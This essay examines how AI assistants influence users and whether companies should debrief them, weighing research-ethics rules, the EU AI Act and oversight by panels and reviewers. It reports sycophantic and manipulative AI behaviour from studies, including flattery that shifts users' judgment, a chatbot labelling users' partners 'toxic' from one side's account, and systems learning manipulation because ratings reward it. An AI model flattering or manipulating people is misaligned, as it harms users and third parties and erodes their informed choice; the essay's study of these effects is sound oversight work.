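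Users can't list for themselves the ways an assistant influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. Even summaries that participants had marked as unhelpful influenced them. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites user research in which people mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviors for ordinary help.

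The right moment for a debriefing is just as unclear. Under the HHS guidance, a benign intervention lasts at most a few hours on a single day, so an assistant exceeds the limit on the second day of use. Some effects appear only with time. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or were in a control group without one. Those who used a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one.

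Nobody could notice a difference of 0.19 points in their own life, let alone trace it to a chatbot, and the researchers found it only by comparing groups. There would have been nothing to report in a debriefing after the first conversation, but after a year a user might already have seen less of an old friend.

The company could send regular notices, for example every three months, listing the tendencies it has found and their average size. *First Impressions* suggests a more personal approach, showing people afterwards how the source they say they preferred compares with the one that actually influenced them. This seems useful for a single decision with two or three sources, but it would be much harder over months of conversation, and the company can report only the effects that someone has thought to measure.

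### One percent of 100 million

If 1 percent of the participants in a 400-person study object, the psychologist can telephone all four of them. The same rate of objection among 100 million users of the warmer assistant would mean a million people, too many to telephone individually.

An assistant also influences people in more than one way. Suppose it has 200 influences, such as a preference for certain sources or a habit of praising first drafts, and there is an independent 0.5 percent chance that a given user would object to each one. The chance that a user would object to none of them is 0.995 to the 200th power, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of users would object to at least one. A committee that reviewed each influence separately could approve all 200 even though most users would object to something.

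The share of users affected depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the same sensitive people object to everything, only 0.5 percent of users are affected, but each objects to 200 influences. If every user objects to just one influence, though not the same one, everyone is affected. The average in all these cases is one objectionable influence per user.

To keep the share of affected users to 5 percent, again assuming independence, the company would need an objection rate of about 1 in 3,900 for each influence. To be confident the rate was that low, it would have to ask nearly 12,000 people about each influence and hear no objections. A psychologist could never do this, but a company with 100 million users could, so scale makes the problem both larger and easier to measure.

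A low average can hide a small group that suffers badly. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe potential for distorting reality was rarer, at 0.076 percent of conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 300,000 daily conversations with signs of severe vulnerability and 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality.

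Suppose 1 in 300 users is severely vulnerable, half of these people would object strongly to the warmer assistant, and nobody else would mind. The overall objection rate would be only 0.17 percent, which would look excellent. Averaging across topics can hide problems in the same way. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Software made up around 40 percent of all use, so a company that samples conversations at random will largely measure whether programmers are satisfied.

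It should therefore report results separately for sensitive topics and vulnerable users. That requires working out from private conversations who is in a crisis, which many users would also object to. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem with software that summarizes groups of conversations so that researchers don't read individual ones. The summaries can reveal a harmful pattern, but they don't identify which user needs help.

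### People who never used the assistant

When the student in the quiz study forgives the psychologist, he speaks for almost everyone the lie affected. An AI assistant's user often can't do the same, because what the user now believes also affects other people.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had discussed their conflict with the sycophantic AI became surer that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends. Their approval of the AI is not evidence that the friend they had quarreled with would approve. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews ways to give third parties some control, including visible recording signals and a right to opt out. These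 can keep an assistant from recording a partner, but they don't stop it from judging the partner on the user's account.

Political influence can affect people who have no connection to any user. Suppose 500,000 people vote on closing a city center to cars, and 200,000 of them use an assistant that favors the closure. The assistant moves 4,000 of these users from no to yes, and the closure wins by 6,000 votes. Without the assistant, it would have lost by 2,000. Even if all 200,000 users endorse the influence in hindsight, shopkeepers who opposed the closure and never used the assistant still lost because of it.

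Ordinary assistants probably don't do this today. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models became much more persuasive when researchers told them to argue for a side, but that ordinary informational conversations did not detectably move people towards the model's own leaning. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. The eight-week experiment with covert arguments found an effect of only 1 percentage point. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

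These are good reasons not to assume that assistants already swing elections. They are less reassuring about a company that gives its assistant a political aim, because the company already has its users' attention. Debriefing individual users, however many, would not settle whether that was acceptable. The company would at least have to publish the instruction that set the aim, so that people who don't use the assistant could object to it before the election.

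### No earlier opinion to go back to

The political scientist knows that a participant rated the closure at 3 before the conversation and at 5 afterwards. A user who has spent a year with the warmer assistant has no such record. He has also changed jobs, read the news and talked to his sister, so even a record would not show which changes in his views came from the assistant.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that much of a conversation's effect can last a month, so someone who talks to an assistant every day may hear the next argument long before the last one has worn off. Waiting a few weeks and asking participants again helps after an experiment, but it doesn't work if the influence never stops.

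Using an assistant can also make people think better of it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used AI advisers repeatedly came to rate them more highly and said they were more likely to act on the advisers' suggestions. Some of this change may be justified, since people also learn what a useful adviser is good for. But the longer a company waits to ask users whether they approve, the more their use of the product may have shaped their answer.

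Telling people the truth does not return them to where they started. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who realized that their confidence rested on flattery. They lost their motivation and began to doubt their work instead of going back to their earlier, modest opinion of themselves. Other users valued the validation, and some felt it had improved their mental health.

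The best remedy is to set up the comparison before the influence begins. The company could keep a random 1 percent of users on the old version for a year and compare them with everyone else to measure the average effect. It could also invite people to record their opinions when they start and show them their answers later, which would help each user judge how much their opinions had changed. Neither these measures nor deleting the conversations would undo the decisions users made during that year.

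### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation in products as well as experiments. Article 5, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

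The company does not have to intend any of this. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings from people during training. The warmer assistant is a similar case. However, the Commission does not count "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm. A company would have trouble calling the result incidental if it had read the experiments on sycophancy and trained on users' ratings anyway.

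In some respects the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques suits assistants better than research rules do. In judging how serious a harm is, authorities can consider how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. *Recital 29* includes harms that build up over time. Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the target group, but they may look at particular people when the manipulation is personalized or mainly hurts the vulnerable.

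The ban's threshold is much higher than the one in research, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The table compares the ban with HHS's advisory committee's interpretation of the American exemption for benign research.

| Question | US exemption for benign research | EU ban on manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Adults who have agreed to take part | Anyone the system affects |
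| May the purpose stay hidden? | Only if people agree to this in advance | Yes, unless all the conditions of the ban hold |
| How much harm is acceptable? | Mild and passing discomfort | Anything short of significant harm |
| How long may it last? | A few hours on one day | No limit |
| Must anyone explain it afterwards? | Researchers should consider it | No |

This ban would probably not cover a chatbot that secretly argued for closing a city center, since being persuaded about traffic is not a significant harm. The Commission says that even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm. EU consumer law has no such threshold and may cover commercial cases that the ban misses. But complying with the AI Act does not show that a company's users would approve of what it did.

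### Advertisers, teachers and doctors

Companies can fairly object that hardly anyone else whose job is to change people's minds has to meet an ethics committee's standards. Advertisers don't debrief people who bought a car, and history teachers spend a year changing what students believe without asking afterward whether they approve of that influence. If a company needed a committee's approval for each change in its assistant's tone, it would make fewer improvements, including ones that reduce flattery.

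This is a good argument against copying the research rules in full, but advertising is a poor model for an assistant. People tolerate one-sided advertisements because they can recognize them and can usually find a rival's advertisement nearby. Someone who asks an assistant which savings account to choose expects advice, not a sales pitch, and no rival takes part in the conversation. Advertising rules fit an assistant only where it labels an advertisement as one.

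Teachers are a better comparison for assistants, because both are supposed to leave people knowing more. But parents can read the textbook, colleagues notice a teacher with strange opinions, and pupils get a different teacher the next year. A private conversation with an assistant has none of these checks, and a large part of the country may be learning from the same model.

An AI assistant seems closer to a doctor or financial adviser than to a researcher running an experiment. Sharma and colleagues note that a doctor affects which treatments patients can get and how they understand their own health, and that the medical profession responds with ethical training and duties towards the patient. Patients can expect advice in their own interest, an honest account of conflicts of interest and an answer when they ask why, even though they don't approve each sentence the doctor speaks. An assistant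 should meet at least this standard when people ask it for advice.

A company that deliberately tests an influence on people should meet the research standard as well. A psychologist needs approval to test whether false praise makes 60 students more persistent. It would be strange if a company could run the same test on 60,000 people without approval just because they are its customers.

### Sampling, panels and outside review

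A company can't debrief 100 million people about everything, but it can debrief some of them properly. Suppose it randomly selects 10,000 users each month, shows them one influence it has measured, and asks whether they object. If 1 percent do, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, as long as everyone answers. The company also needs a comparison group of people never exposed to that influence.

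If 1 in 300 users were severely vulnerable, a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 33 of them. The company would need to seek out more and take particular care in how it debriefs them. Debriefing a sample also gives no remedy to the other 99.99 million users. If many people in the sample object, the company should change the assistant for everyone and tell everyone why.

An AI company may not want to debrief its users. In the experiment with the DISARM interface, participants trusted AI in general less after learning of the manipulative AI's hidden incentive than they had before the study, whether or not they had seen warnings during the conversation. A company that debriefs its customers honestly may lose some of them to a competitor that doesn't, so regulators would probably have to require every large provider to conduct sampled debriefings.

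A standing panel of users can review some changes before release. It is best suited to deliberate choices, such as whether to show sponsored products or remember conversations about health. The company should replace members regularly, since long use of the assistant may make them more favorable toward it, and include people who don't use the assistant but are affected by it. Like the panels that psychologists consult, this one will sometimes misjudge an influence its members haven't experienced, and it can't consider a tendency that nobody has noticed.

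Outside reviewers could look for such tendencies without having to approve every update. They could concentrate on changes meant to affect what people believe or buy, and on training that rewards users' approval. They would need to see the assistant's instructions, the results of the company's experiments and the kind of data that Sharma and colleagues used. Two of those four researchers work at Anthropic, and outsiders can rarely study users' conversations with a company's assistant without the company's cooperation.

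The Zurich committee gave good advice and the researchers ignored it, so reviewers also need the power to delay a release. Reviewers' fees should not depend on the company's goodwill. Even then, reviewers could not have judged the warmer assistant properly on the day of its release, when people knew only that users liked it. They would have to compare its users some months later with people who had kept the old version, and they would need the power to order the company to withdraw an update that millions had come to enjoy.
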